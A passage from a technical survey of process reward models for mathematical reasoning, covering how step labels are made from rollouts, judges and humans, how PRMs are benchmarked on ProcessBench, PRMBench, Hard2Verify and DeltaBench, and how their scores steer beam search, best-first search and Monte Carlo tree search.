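If the labels are meant to show whether a step is correct, rollouts produce errors that more samples won't fix. They give high scores to mistakes that the policy later repairs, like the flawed step in the earlier example, and low scores to sound steps from which it can't finish the solution, like the hard route.

With hard labels, using more rollouts makes a wrong step more likely to be labeled correct. If the policy repairs a mistake one time in ten, the mistake will be labeled correct 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 97% of the time with 32.

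Ding and colleagues measured both errors against the human labels in ProcessBench. They ran eight rollouts per step with each of four small open models and recorded the first step from which every rollout failed. On problems that a model rarely solved, this step tended to come before the real mistake, because the model could not finish even from correct work. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, labels that came too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved, which is consistent with it being good at repairing mistakes. Late labels were spread more evenly for the weaker Llama3.1-8B.

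A stronger completer therefore has mixed effects, because it reaches the right answer from more of the sound steps but also repairs more of the flawed ones. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels on part of PRM800K. Agreement was only 61% to 67% and did not rise with model size. Labels from a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels 63% of the time, compared with 66% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

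The paper also gives an example of each error in a trained PRM's scores. In a solution for the largest prime factor of 10101, one step treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. A PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels gave this step 0.89. The same PRM gave 0.40 to a step in another solution that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23.

### The same test for four sets of labels

A third source of labels is a language model that judges whether each step of a solution is correct, without running any rollouts. This avoids both errors above, but the model can mark a fluent but wrong step as correct.

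Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared the three sources by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model and testing them on ProcessBench. The table gives F1 scores for ProcessBench's four groups of problems, from grade-school on the left to olympiad on the right.

| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
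| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with the fewest training samples, and they did so on olympiad problems even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems. But this row also differs from the others in its solutions, which a policy based on GPT-4 wrote and OpenAI selected for convincing mistakes.

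The two middle rows are a fairer comparison because they use identical problems and solutions. The judge's labels were better by 6.4 points on average, but 13 points worse on grade-school problems. Their advantage came almost entirely from the two hardest groups, where the completer most often fails to complete the solution even when the steps so far are sound. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted 41% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 97% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels.

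The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores 61.2 when it takes the test itself, so the much smaller PRM lost about 15 points in learning from it.

ProcessBench tests whether a PRM agrees with humans about which step is wrong, so none of this shows that rollouts estimate value poorly. A PRM that correctly gave 0.70 to the flawed step in the earlier example would lose credit for missing the mistake. Some of the rejections of olympiad solutions may also reflect accurate estimates, because a sound step has a value near zero if the policy almost never solves the problem from there. To test the labels as values, researchers would need to run new rollouts from many prefixes and compare the success rates with the scores.

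### Consensus filtering and the choice of threshold

Labels from a judge and labels from rollouts tend to contain different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both put the first error at the same step. This *consensus filtering* left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on those did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

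To train the PRMs they released, the team filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version, which produced the flamingo scores, reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 from human labels. But filtering cannot remove errors that both sources share. It probably also discards many of the solutions in which the mistake is hardest to locate, so the PRM trains on fewer of them.

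Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels gave similar results before filtering, but afterward hard labels gave clearly better results, both in locating mistakes and in choosing solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to soft labels giving some correct steps a value below 1, which they object to in general, and partly to success rates being rough estimates when they come from only eight rollouts.

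They then varied how many successful rollouts a step needed for a positive label. Requiring more than one made the PRM worse on both tests, and the results declined further as the requirement rose. They recommend counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeds.

In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied PRMs for problems that include images, using a dataset of 565,096 solutions with 16 rollouts per step. A step got a positive label even if only a few of its rollouts succeeded. They argue that these labels act as noise, because the few successes often come from rollouts that later correct a mistake.

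The two findings are compatible. Raising the threshold turns every doubtful positive label into a negative one, which is wrong whenever the step was sound but the solution was hard to finish from there. Li and colleagues instead avoided solutions with many doubtful labels. They selected solutions that contained both correct and incorrect steps and whose positive steps had high success rates. Training on the best 10% of the dataset by these criteria worked as well as training on all of it. Even a random quarter came fairly close, which suggests that adding more labels of the same quality would have helped little.

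### Making value labels less noisy

For developers who do want to estimate value, the aim is to reduce sampling error without paying for more rollouts. The method of Sun and colleagues uses the consistency condition from the previous section, by which the value of a prefix equals the average value of its possible next steps. Rollouts from the next step therefore also contain information about the current one, and the developer has already paid for them. The new label is a weighted average of the two estimates:

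label = c · (estimate at this step) + (1 − c) · (estimate at the next step)

The label is still unbiased as long as the policy that runs the rollouts also wrote the next step. Any gain in precision depends on how much the possible next steps differ in value. Suppose the current value is 0.50 and each step gets eight rollouts. If the next values typically differ from 0.50 by 0.10, the best choice of c lowers the standard error from 0.18 to 0.13. If they typically differ by 0.30, the standard error only falls to about 0.16.

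The spread of the next values is unknown in advance, so the method estimates it from the PRM's own predictions, assuming a normal distribution. It then tries several preset weights and keeps the original label if none of them seems to help. In a simulation, the improvement was about the same as that from raising the number of rollouts from eight to ten.

The gains in practice were small and uneven. When the PRM picked one of 32 solutions to each MATH500 problem, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8% for a PRM built on a DeepSeek model but stayed at 29.0% for one built on a Qwen model.

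A related limitation is that eight rollouts can produce only nine different soft labels, from 0/8 to 8/8, while the true value can be anything in between. In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) train the PRM to predict a probability for each of the nine results and use the probability-weighted average of the results as its score. This improved accuracy by about 1 to 2 percentage points. Neither method addresses repaired mistakes or unfinished sound steps, because those are not errors in estimating value.

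### Making correctness labels more accurate

Ding and colleagues correct for the completer's strength by dividing a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time from the start and 30% after a given step, the label becomes 0.75 instead of 0.30, so the problem's difficulty no longer lowers the step's label. They use these adjusted labels only for the last two steps before the apparent error, where late detection is most likely, and hard labels elsewhere. They also leave out problems the completer rarely solves. With labels from small models, these changes together raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

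*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* uses a language model to check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. For one completer, this raised agreement with human labels from 61% to 68%, or to 71% when a larger model did the checking. The average F1 of the resulting PRM rose from 30.4 to 44.3.

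Correct steps from which the policy could not complete the solution need a different treatment, because a failed rollout gives no evidence that the earlier step was correct. In the same paper, the PRM revises its own training labels to address this. Wherever its score differs from a label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. Three rounds, with the threshold falling from 0.3 to 0.1, brought the average F1 to 57.4. This works only if a large disagreement usually means that the label is wrong. If the PRM has learned a systematic error, the procedure can introduce that error into the labels.

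*GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks steps with mathematical software instead of another language model. The system explores several continuations of each prefix in a search tree, translates the steps into queries for Wolfram Alpha and records whether each step passes. It then combines these results with whether the final answer is correct, and uses the sign of the total as the label. The PRM also learns to write a short explanation with its verdict.

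GroundedPRM, trained on 40,000 examples, reached an average F1 of 39.7, compared with 31.5 for the best automatically labeled PRM it was compared with. The comparison left out the Qwen team's PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels, which scored about the same (40.1), so GroundedPRM's advantage is mainly that it needs much less data. It also scored higher than a PRM trained on the same number of human-labeled examples, but its lead shrank from 9.1 points at 10,000 examples to 0.7 at 40,000.

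The system depends on both sources of evidence. Without the final answers, the average F1 was 35.0, because the software catches faulty arithmetic but often misses flaws in the logic. The average was only 1.7 without the software checks. PRMs trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels score far higher, so the 1.7 probably reflects this particular training setup more than a general weakness of labels based on final answers.

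The most radical proposal uses no step labels and no final answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, start from the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to text. They insert a plus sign after every step before a supposed first mistake and a minus sign after the mistake itself. The more probable the model finds these signs, the more plausible the supposed position is:

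score(j) = ln P(minus after step j) + Σ ln P(plus after step t), summing over the steps t before j

One method scores several solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones, and trains a PRM to choose mistake positions with high joint scores. The method needed a correction because the joint score could become very high when every solution was marked as having its mistake at the same position, even if those marks were wrong.

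The trained PRM scored 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when the same language model judged each solution separately. The PRM's average of about 48 is higher than the Qwen team got from 860,000 solutions with rollout labels, but Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that the best supervised PRMs are still better at locating mistakes. Their method also needs a model that can already judge reasoning fairly well. Since training includes no outside check, the PRM will also accept a mistake if this model consistently accepts it as correct.

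## How process reward models are tested

Developers usually test a process reward model (PRM) in one of two ways. In a best-of-N test, the PRM picks one of N solutions to each problem, and its score is how often the chosen solution has the right final answer. That score can be compared with the accuracy of majority voting among the same N solutions, which needs no PRM, and with the share of problems that have at least one right solution, which is the highest score any method of picking could reach. In the other test, used in ProcessBench, the PRM has to find the first wrong step in a solution.

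Best-of-N is easier to set up than the error-finding test because it requires only known answers. The error-finding test requires experts to label the errors, and even they struggle to do so. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the first error. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the test leaves out many cases that are hard even for people.

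### Turning step scores into one number

Best-of-N requires one score per solution, so developers combine the step scores, usually by taking their product, minimum or average, or by using only the last score. The right rule depends on whether the step scores measure correctness or value, and each rule can fail.

Suppose a solution has four steps. The first has a 60% probability of being correct, the other three are certain to be correct if the first is, and the final answer is correct exactly when the first step is. Two PRMs score this solution with perfect accuracy. One gives the probability that each step is correct if the earlier ones are, and the other gives the probability that the final answer is correct.

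| Meaning of the scores | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step is correct | 0.60, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The final answer will be right | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The true chance of a right answer is 0.60. Multiplying works in the first row because each score covers a separate risk. In the second row, all four scores include the doubt about step 1, so the product counts it four times. A two-step solution with scores of 0.40 and 0.40 would rank above this one, with a product of 0.16, even though it is less likely to be right.

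The last score is right in the second row but doesn't reflect the problem in the first at all. The minimum is right in both, but only because there is a single doubtful step. If two independent steps are each 60% likely to be correct, the chance that both are correct is 0.36, but the minimum is still 0.60. With averaging, high scores on sound steps offset a low score on a bad one, especially in longer solutions. The product instead penalizes longer solutions, since 5 steps at 0.95 give 0.77 and 15 give 0.46.

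The PRMs trained by Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team followed this logic, and the last score worked best for those trained on rollouts. Other developers' PRMs followed it less clearly. The original Math-Shepherd PRM averaged 64.1% with the last score and 64.2% with the product. For two similarly trained PRMs from the RLHFlow project, the figures were 63.9% and 64.2% for one, and 63.1% and 64.9% for the other. The product may have done slightly better because it combines several noisy estimates, while the last score is only one.

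### Best-of-8 results

Zhang and colleagues also ran the most detailed best-of-N comparison. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, then ranked the solutions by the product of their step scores. The first PRMs they trained gave an average accuracy of 64.4% to 65.5%, slightly below the 66.2% from majority voting, which takes the most common answer without using a PRM. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they eventually released reached 67.6%.

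| Method of choosing | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2 | – |
| PRM, rollout labels (Math-Shepherd data) | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| PRM, rollout labels (Qwen data) | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| PRM, judge labels (Qwen data) | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Released PRM, 7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Released PRM, 72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |
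| Ceiling (any of the eight is right) | 74.7 | – |

The PRMs trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels, judge labels and human labels rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The PRM trained on rollout labels was the best at choosing among eight finished solutions (best-of-8) and the worst at finding errors. This pattern isn't general, because the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data came last on both tests and the released PRMs did well on both. Best-of-8 scores also differ by only about half a point from one label source to the next.

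A comparison of the two 72-billion-parameter models shows that a best-of-N result can reveal little about step scores. When the outcome reward model (ORM) scored one step at a time, it was about half as good as the process reward model (PRM) at finding errors, but it chose almost equally good solutions.

More candidate solutions did not help the PRMs much. With 64 solutions per problem and a slightly different group of test sets, majority voting averaged 56.3%, the 7B PRM 56.1%, the 72B PRM 59.2% and the ORM 60.5%. The ORM's lead over the 72B PRM comes entirely from the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems. On the other five sets, the 72B PRM is ahead by about a point.

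Results also depend heavily on the policy, the model that writes the solutions. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) ran a best-of-8 test on solutions from QwQ, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team. Averaged over MATH and OlympiadBench, majority voting reached 56.1%, while seven PRMs reached 72.7% to 75.1%. Depending on the policy, a developer could therefore report that PRMs barely match majority voting or that they beat it by 17 points.

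### Why the two tests disagree

Best-of-N results depend only on final answers, and many solutions with right answers contain reasoning errors. Among ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A PRM's best-of-N result gets worse if it correctly gives such a solution a low score and picks one with a wrong answer instead, but it gets credit if it misses the error and picks the flawed solution.

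The tests also depend on different properties of the scores. Best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank solutions to the same problem. Finding an error requires comparing each score with a cut-off, which is usually the same for every problem. A PRM that scores every step of hard problems too low may still rank the solutions well, but it will reject most of the correct ones. This happened on OlympiadBench with the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels.

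Estimates vary on how closely error-finding scores match best-of-N results. Song and colleagues compared the best-of-8 results of seven PRMs with the models' scores on PRMBench, another error-finding test, and found a rank correlation of −0.05, essentially none. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest error-finding score of the seven but chose better solutions than the Qwen team's 7B PRM. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a correlation of about 0.52 between ProcessBench and best-of-N, based on the Qwen team's results. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found a positive relationship in their own experiment with six PRMs, but it was too weak to predict which PRM would choose the best solutions. With so few PRMs, none of these estimates is precise. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends always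 reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy, since the two measure different properties.

### Signs of grading the answer

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the right final answer through flawed reasoning. These are useful because a scorer that looks only at answers will approve all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open PRMs on these cases, including two that they had released themselves. Across all 521 cases, their two PRMs identified the faulty step about 56% and 66% of the time, while the other nine ranged from 4% to 33%.

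When a solution's score is the product or the minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score has the most influence on its rank. Four open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. If every step were equally likely to get the lowest score, this would happen in about 12% of eight-step solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so in these cases the ranking depends mainly on how the PRM scores the answer rather than the reasoning.

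Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers who tune their PRMs for best-of-N turn them into something close to ORMs. But tuning may not be the whole explanation. An accurate estimate of value should also be lowest at the end of a wrong solution, when the policy can no longer recover, and stay high after a mistake that the policy is likely to repair. Math-Shepherd's PRM learned from rollouts, and two of the other three PRMs learned from labels on whole solutions, so their training targets could produce both patterns without any tuning for best-of-N. Either way, good best-of-N results from such a PRM are weak evidence that its scores on earlier steps are accurate.

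### Recent results at finding errors

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, the best PRM in its comparison scored 56.5, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model used as a judge, scored 87.9. The Qwen team's released PRMs narrowed the gap a month later, but progress since then has been slow. A Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest overall in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026.

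*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a PRM that writes a short analysis before judging each step. Its input includes its verdicts on earlier steps and the rest of the solution. The later steps help it judge reasoning that takes detours, where a step that looks wrong at first may turn out to be useful. Without them, the model put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases, compared with 15.7% with them. However, it cannot score a solution in this way until the policy has completed it.

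The table compares several scorers on four tests. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use the same kind of F1 score, but PRMBench and DeltaBench each use a different measure, so their scores are comparable only within a column.

| Scorer | Type | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 65.5 | 32.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 68.2 | 37.3 | 26.4 |
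| GPRM-14B | PRM | 75.8 | 74.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 61.9 | 66.8 | – | 30.9 |
| o1-mini | Judge | 87.9 | 68.8 | – | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | – | 67.8 | – | 28.4 |
| GPT-5 | Judge | – | – | 69.7 | – |

**PRMBench** tests whether PRMs can detect specific kinds of error. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain one of eight kinds of flaw, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a circular argument. A ninth category contains only correct alternative solutions. Human testers scored 83.8. Some PRMs approved almost every step, including one from RLHFlow that correctly classified 95% of correct steps but only 13% of faulty ones.

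The Qwen PRMs scored about 50 on redundant steps, no better than random guessing. But a redundant step can be correct, so a PRM that judges only correctness should mark it correct. GPRM does much better in this category, which accounts for part of its lead. The second stage of GPRM's training also used PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's problems. This can explain little of the lead, because the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.9 before that stage and 73.9 after it.

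**Hard2Verify** (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses much harder problems than earlier step-level tests. Most of the reasoning in those tests is elementary, as *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) points out. Pandit, Xu and colleagues collected 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of them without a short answer to check. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve the problems, and experts then spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps. A step failed if it was wrong, lacked a proper justification or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, steps 3 and 4 of the flamingo solution would fail too.

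The larger Qwen PRM scored 37.3 at finding the first error on this test, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. It scored 35.5 at marking every step right or wrong, where random guessing would score 50. The rule about earlier mistakes could lower the score for marking every step, but it doesn't affect the search for the first error. Many judges also failed. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench, and weaker judges generally approved nearly every step. In one case, a judge accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input.

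A judge can improve by reasoning for longer, which a PRM that scores in a single pass cannot do. When marking every step, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote among many quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement. Stronger models have since superseded all the judges in this test, so the gap between judges and PRMs may now be larger.

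**DeltaBench** tests scorers on the long, exploratory reasoning that newer models write before they answer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 such solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging about 4,400 tokens. They grouped the steps into sections, and a scorer had to find every faulty section. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, scored 40.8. Here the smaller Qwen PRM beat both o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The judges' scores fell as solutions grew longer, while the scores of the PRMs, which evaluate the sections in order, changed less.

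Part of the difficulty for PRMs was choosing the cut-off score below which a section counts as faulty. He et al. did not trust cut-offs from other tests on such different text, so they counted a section as faulty if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. They also checked, without using a cut-off, whether the lowest-scoring section in each solution was faulty. For the smaller Qwen PRM, that section was faulty in 49% of solutions.

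Reasoning models used as judges clearly outperform PRMs on ProcessBench and on difficult proofs, but not on every test. Their advantage is also smaller when they choose among finished solutions. In the Qwen team's best-of-8 test, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 65.3% when it judged each solution separately and 67.6% when it compared solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament. The much smaller 7B PRM also averaged 67.6%.

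Models that solve problems well don't always judge solutions well. Liu and colleagues found that models that solve more mathematics and coding problems are generally better at recognizing correct solutions. But *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell valid proofs from invalid ones in the formal language Lean, found that specialized theorem provers scored only 12.8%, compared with 70.1% for the best general models and 52.8% for open models trained as judges.

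### Subjects other than mathematics

Most PRMs are trained only on mathematics, and how well they transfer depends on how similar the new subject is. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who developed the PRM VersaPRM. PRMs trained on mathematics carried over to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. Zeng and colleagues then generated training examples from several subjects, including law, philosophy and biology, and a PRM trained on these did better across those subjects. This result supports the view that narrow training data causes much of the problem, but it doesn't show that the same PRM would handle a subject missing from its training.

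In the Qwen team's tests, when a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions, the released 7B PRM averaged 69.9% in best-of-8, slightly below majority voting at 70.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 7B PRM may struggle to supervise a policy ten times its size. But the shortfall comes from one of the seven test sets, a set of multiple-choice STEM questions on which the PRM reached 76.4% and majority voting 84.9%. On the other six sets, all of them mathematics, the PRM was ahead by about a point on average. Subject alone can't explain the shortfall either, because the same PRM slightly beat majority voting on the STEM questions when a smaller policy wrote the solutions.

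On DeltaBench, the 7B PRM scored slightly higher in science (31.1) and general reasoning (34.2) than in mathematics (29.6), and lowest in programming (23.8). These scores are too low to count as successful transfer. They suggest that this PRM performs poorly on long, exploratory reasoning even in mathematics, the subject it was trained on.

Researchers have also begun to test step scores on agents. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues applied GPRM, without further training, to records of failed agent tasks. The 14B version found the earliest mistake in 54% of them, compared with 45% for a debugging method based on GPT-4.1. GPRM was given the whole record, so it could use evidence of what went wrong later. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test for agents that use software tools, adding step-level scores to a judgment of the outcome improved the choice among attempts. The results were still well below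 the ceiling of 77.4%, the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt.

### What neither test measures

A PRM can do well on both tests even if its scores are wrong as probabilities. Suppose someone squares every score, so that 0.60 becomes 0.36 and 0.90 becomes 0.81. Best-of-N still picks the same solutions, whether it ranks them by the product, the minimum or the last score, because squaring doesn't change the ranking. Error-finding results also stay the same if the cut-off moves from 0.50 to 0.25. Researchers do adjust cut-offs, and for some of the PRMs on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues chose the one that gave the best F1 on the grade-school problems. But at most one of the two sets of scores can be calibrated, meaning that the scores match the actual rates of success. Finding out which set is calibrated, if either, requires comparing the scores with the success rates of new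 rollouts.

The error-finding tests also use solutions that weren't selected for high PRM scores. In practice, PRMs are mainly used to select solutions, and selection favors the ones they overrate. Suppose a PRM gives a top score to 5% of wrong solutions, and these errors are independent. If a policy generates eight wrong solutions to a hard problem, the chance that at least one gets a top score is 34%, and with 64 wrong solutions it rises to 96%. A test on unselected solutions would show the same 5% error rate in both cases. Best-of-N tests do include some selection, but usually from only eight complete solutions, all generated without any influence from the PRM.

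## Using step scores to steer a search

A guided search uses PRM scores to choose which unfinished solutions to keep, so it can drop a sound one that scores too low. Search procedures differ in how often they make this choice.

### Where each procedure consults the PRM

*Greedy search* builds a single solution. The policy writes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores each one, and the search keeps the highest-scored candidate and discards the rest. This repeats until the policy states an answer. The search never returns to a discarded candidate, so one bad choice ruins the solution unless the policy later corrects the mistake.

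*Beam search* keeps several prefixes at each depth. In one version that Cinquin and colleagues tested, the policy generates six continuations of each of four prefixes, the PRM scores all 24, and the search keeps the top four. The ranking can use the newest score alone or the total of all scores so far. A sound prefix is kept if it ranks in the top four, so small scoring errors do less harm than in greedy search.

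*Best-first search* keeps a list of every prefix the policy has not yet extended and always extends the one with the highest score. It can go back when a line of reasoning starts to score badly. However, it has to compare scores across depths, such as a two-step prefix against a nine-step one. If short prefixes score higher because they have had fewer chances to go wrong, the search keeps returning to them and may run out of budget before it completes a solution.

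*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) repeats a cycle of four operations. It starts at the problem and moves down the tree of prefixes already written, at each fork usually taking the branch with the highest value of

average score + α · √(ln N(parent) / N(branch))

where N counts earlier visits and α sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for branches it has rarely visited, so they get another try even if their average is low. At the end of the path, the policy writes new next steps, then completes a solution from there. The PRM scores that solution, and the search updates the average of every prefix on the path. *AIRL-S* (2025) follows this scheme with α = 1.25.

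In the version Cinquin and colleagues used, the PRM scores only finished solutions, so a prefix's average depends on the scores of its completions rather than on a PRM estimate of the unfinished solution. The drawback is that each cycle takes more computation, because it requires a complete solution.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) describes *lookahead search*, a variant of beam search. The policy first generates up to k further steps from each candidate, and the search keeps or drops the candidate based on the PRM's score after those steps. With k = 0, it is ordinary beam search.

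### A comparison on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues compared guided search with best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to the AIME competition. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and its companion PRM, the one from the flamingo example, as the scorer.

They also tested a method of their own, a greedy search that decides at each step how many candidates to sample. If m is the best score so far and f is the unknown score of the next candidate, the search keeps sampling as long as

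E[max(0, f − m)] > c

The left side is the expected improvement, which the method estimates from the scores so far, and c is the penalty for drawing another sample. In the better of two versions, c increased as the remaining budget shrank.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (best-of-8 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (any of the eight is right) | 79.8 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7 | 1.0 |
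| Beam search, total score | 71.9 | 2.6 |
| Beam search, newest score | 71.8 | 2.5 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Majority voting | 71.4 | 1.0 |
| Greedy search, adaptive | 71.4 | 1.7 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2 | 2.3 |
| MCTS | 71.2 | 10.9 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 8.0 |

No search method did better than best-of-8. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse, but greedy search was. The comparison favored beam search and MCTS, which used enough tokens per problem to generate about 20 and nearly 90 complete solutions, respectively, instead of eight. Greedy search with six candidates used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower.

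Two of the averages are misleading. Best-first search reached a finished solution in only 52.7% of runs, so running out of budget explains much of its shortfall. Its outputs averaged 5.3 steps, compared with 9.7 for best-of-8, which is consistent with a search that keeps returning to short prefixes. Cinquin and colleagues tried a variant meant to favor longer prefixes, and it reached 48.1%. But the formula they give multiplies the score by the number of levels remaining, which would favor shorter prefixes, so the result doesn't clearly test whether favoring longer ones helps.

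One test set, the multiple-choice questions of MMLU_STEM, lowers the average for MCTS. MCTS scored 31.7% there, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8 and 54.6% even for best-first search. A fault in that run seems more likely than bad PRM scores, because best-of-8 used the same PRM to score finished solutions. Without this set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, so the two are about equally accurate, though they require very different amounts of computation.

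### Why early scores correlate less with the outcome

Cinquin and colleagues blame unreliable step scores. The correlation between the PRM's score and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. They conclude that the PRM estimates the value of early prefixes poorly.

But the correlation would also fall for a perfect scorer, because early in a solution the outcome is still open. If every score equals the true chance of success, the correlation between score and outcome is

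correlation = (standard deviation of the scores) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the overall success rate. Suppose half the prefixes have a value of 0.4 and half have a value of 0.8. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and p is 0.6, so the correlation is only 0.41. If a few more steps spread the values out to 0.2 and 1.0, it rises to 0.82, and once every answer is known it is 1. The scorer made no errors at any point.

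A drop from 0.5 to 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that the PRM is worse at scoring early steps. The 0.5 near the end is more informative, because a scorer that could recognize right answers would come close to 1 there.

The other main evidence is the gap of 7.1 points between best-of-8 and the ceiling. The policy often wrote a right solution that the PRM failed to pick. But when best-of-8 ranks by the last score, only the scores of finished solutions matter, so the gap doesn't measure how well the PRM scores partial ones. The gap also includes lucky guesses. The three largest gaps, 16 to 19 points, are all on multiple-choice sets, where eight attempts at four or five options will often hit the right one by chance. The gap on MATH is 4 points.

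The greedy searches are better evidence about step scores. Raising the number of candidate steps from 6 to 20 did not raise accuracy, although a PRM that ranked steps by their true chance of leading to a correct answer should benefit from having more to choose from. But the extra candidates may have been no better than the first six. The PRM may also have given nearly equal scores to several correct steps, since Zhang and colleagues built it to judge whether a step is correct, not whether it will lead to a correct answer.

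Scores were less informative on unfamiliar problems. Until about 30 steps before the end, the correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM had trained on, than on the other sets combined. The pattern has many exceptions, though. For the last score of a finished solution, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH and 0.56 on GSM8K, but the unfamiliar sets SVAMP and AIME 2024 reached 0.70 and 0.62. It was only 0.14 on CARP_EN. Correlations also depend on how many answers are right, so comparing them across easy and hard sets is risky.

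### Checking the scores against rollouts

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the scores with the success rates of new rollouts, separately at each distance from the end. If the scores matched equally well at every distance, the open outcome would explain the falling correlation. If they matched worse on early prefixes, the PRM's scoring would be at fault. A search chooses between continuations of the same problem, so it would also help to know how often the higher-scoring candidate has the higher success rate.

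*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the closest published experiment, which tested the same PRM. The researchers had six small policies write eight solutions per problem and ran eight rollouts from every prefix. The PRM's scores were usually higher than the rollouts' success rates. When prefixes with similar scores were grouped, the average gap between score and success rate for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy was 0.10 on MATH500 and 0.35 on AIME problems. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, the gap was 0.28 on MATH500.

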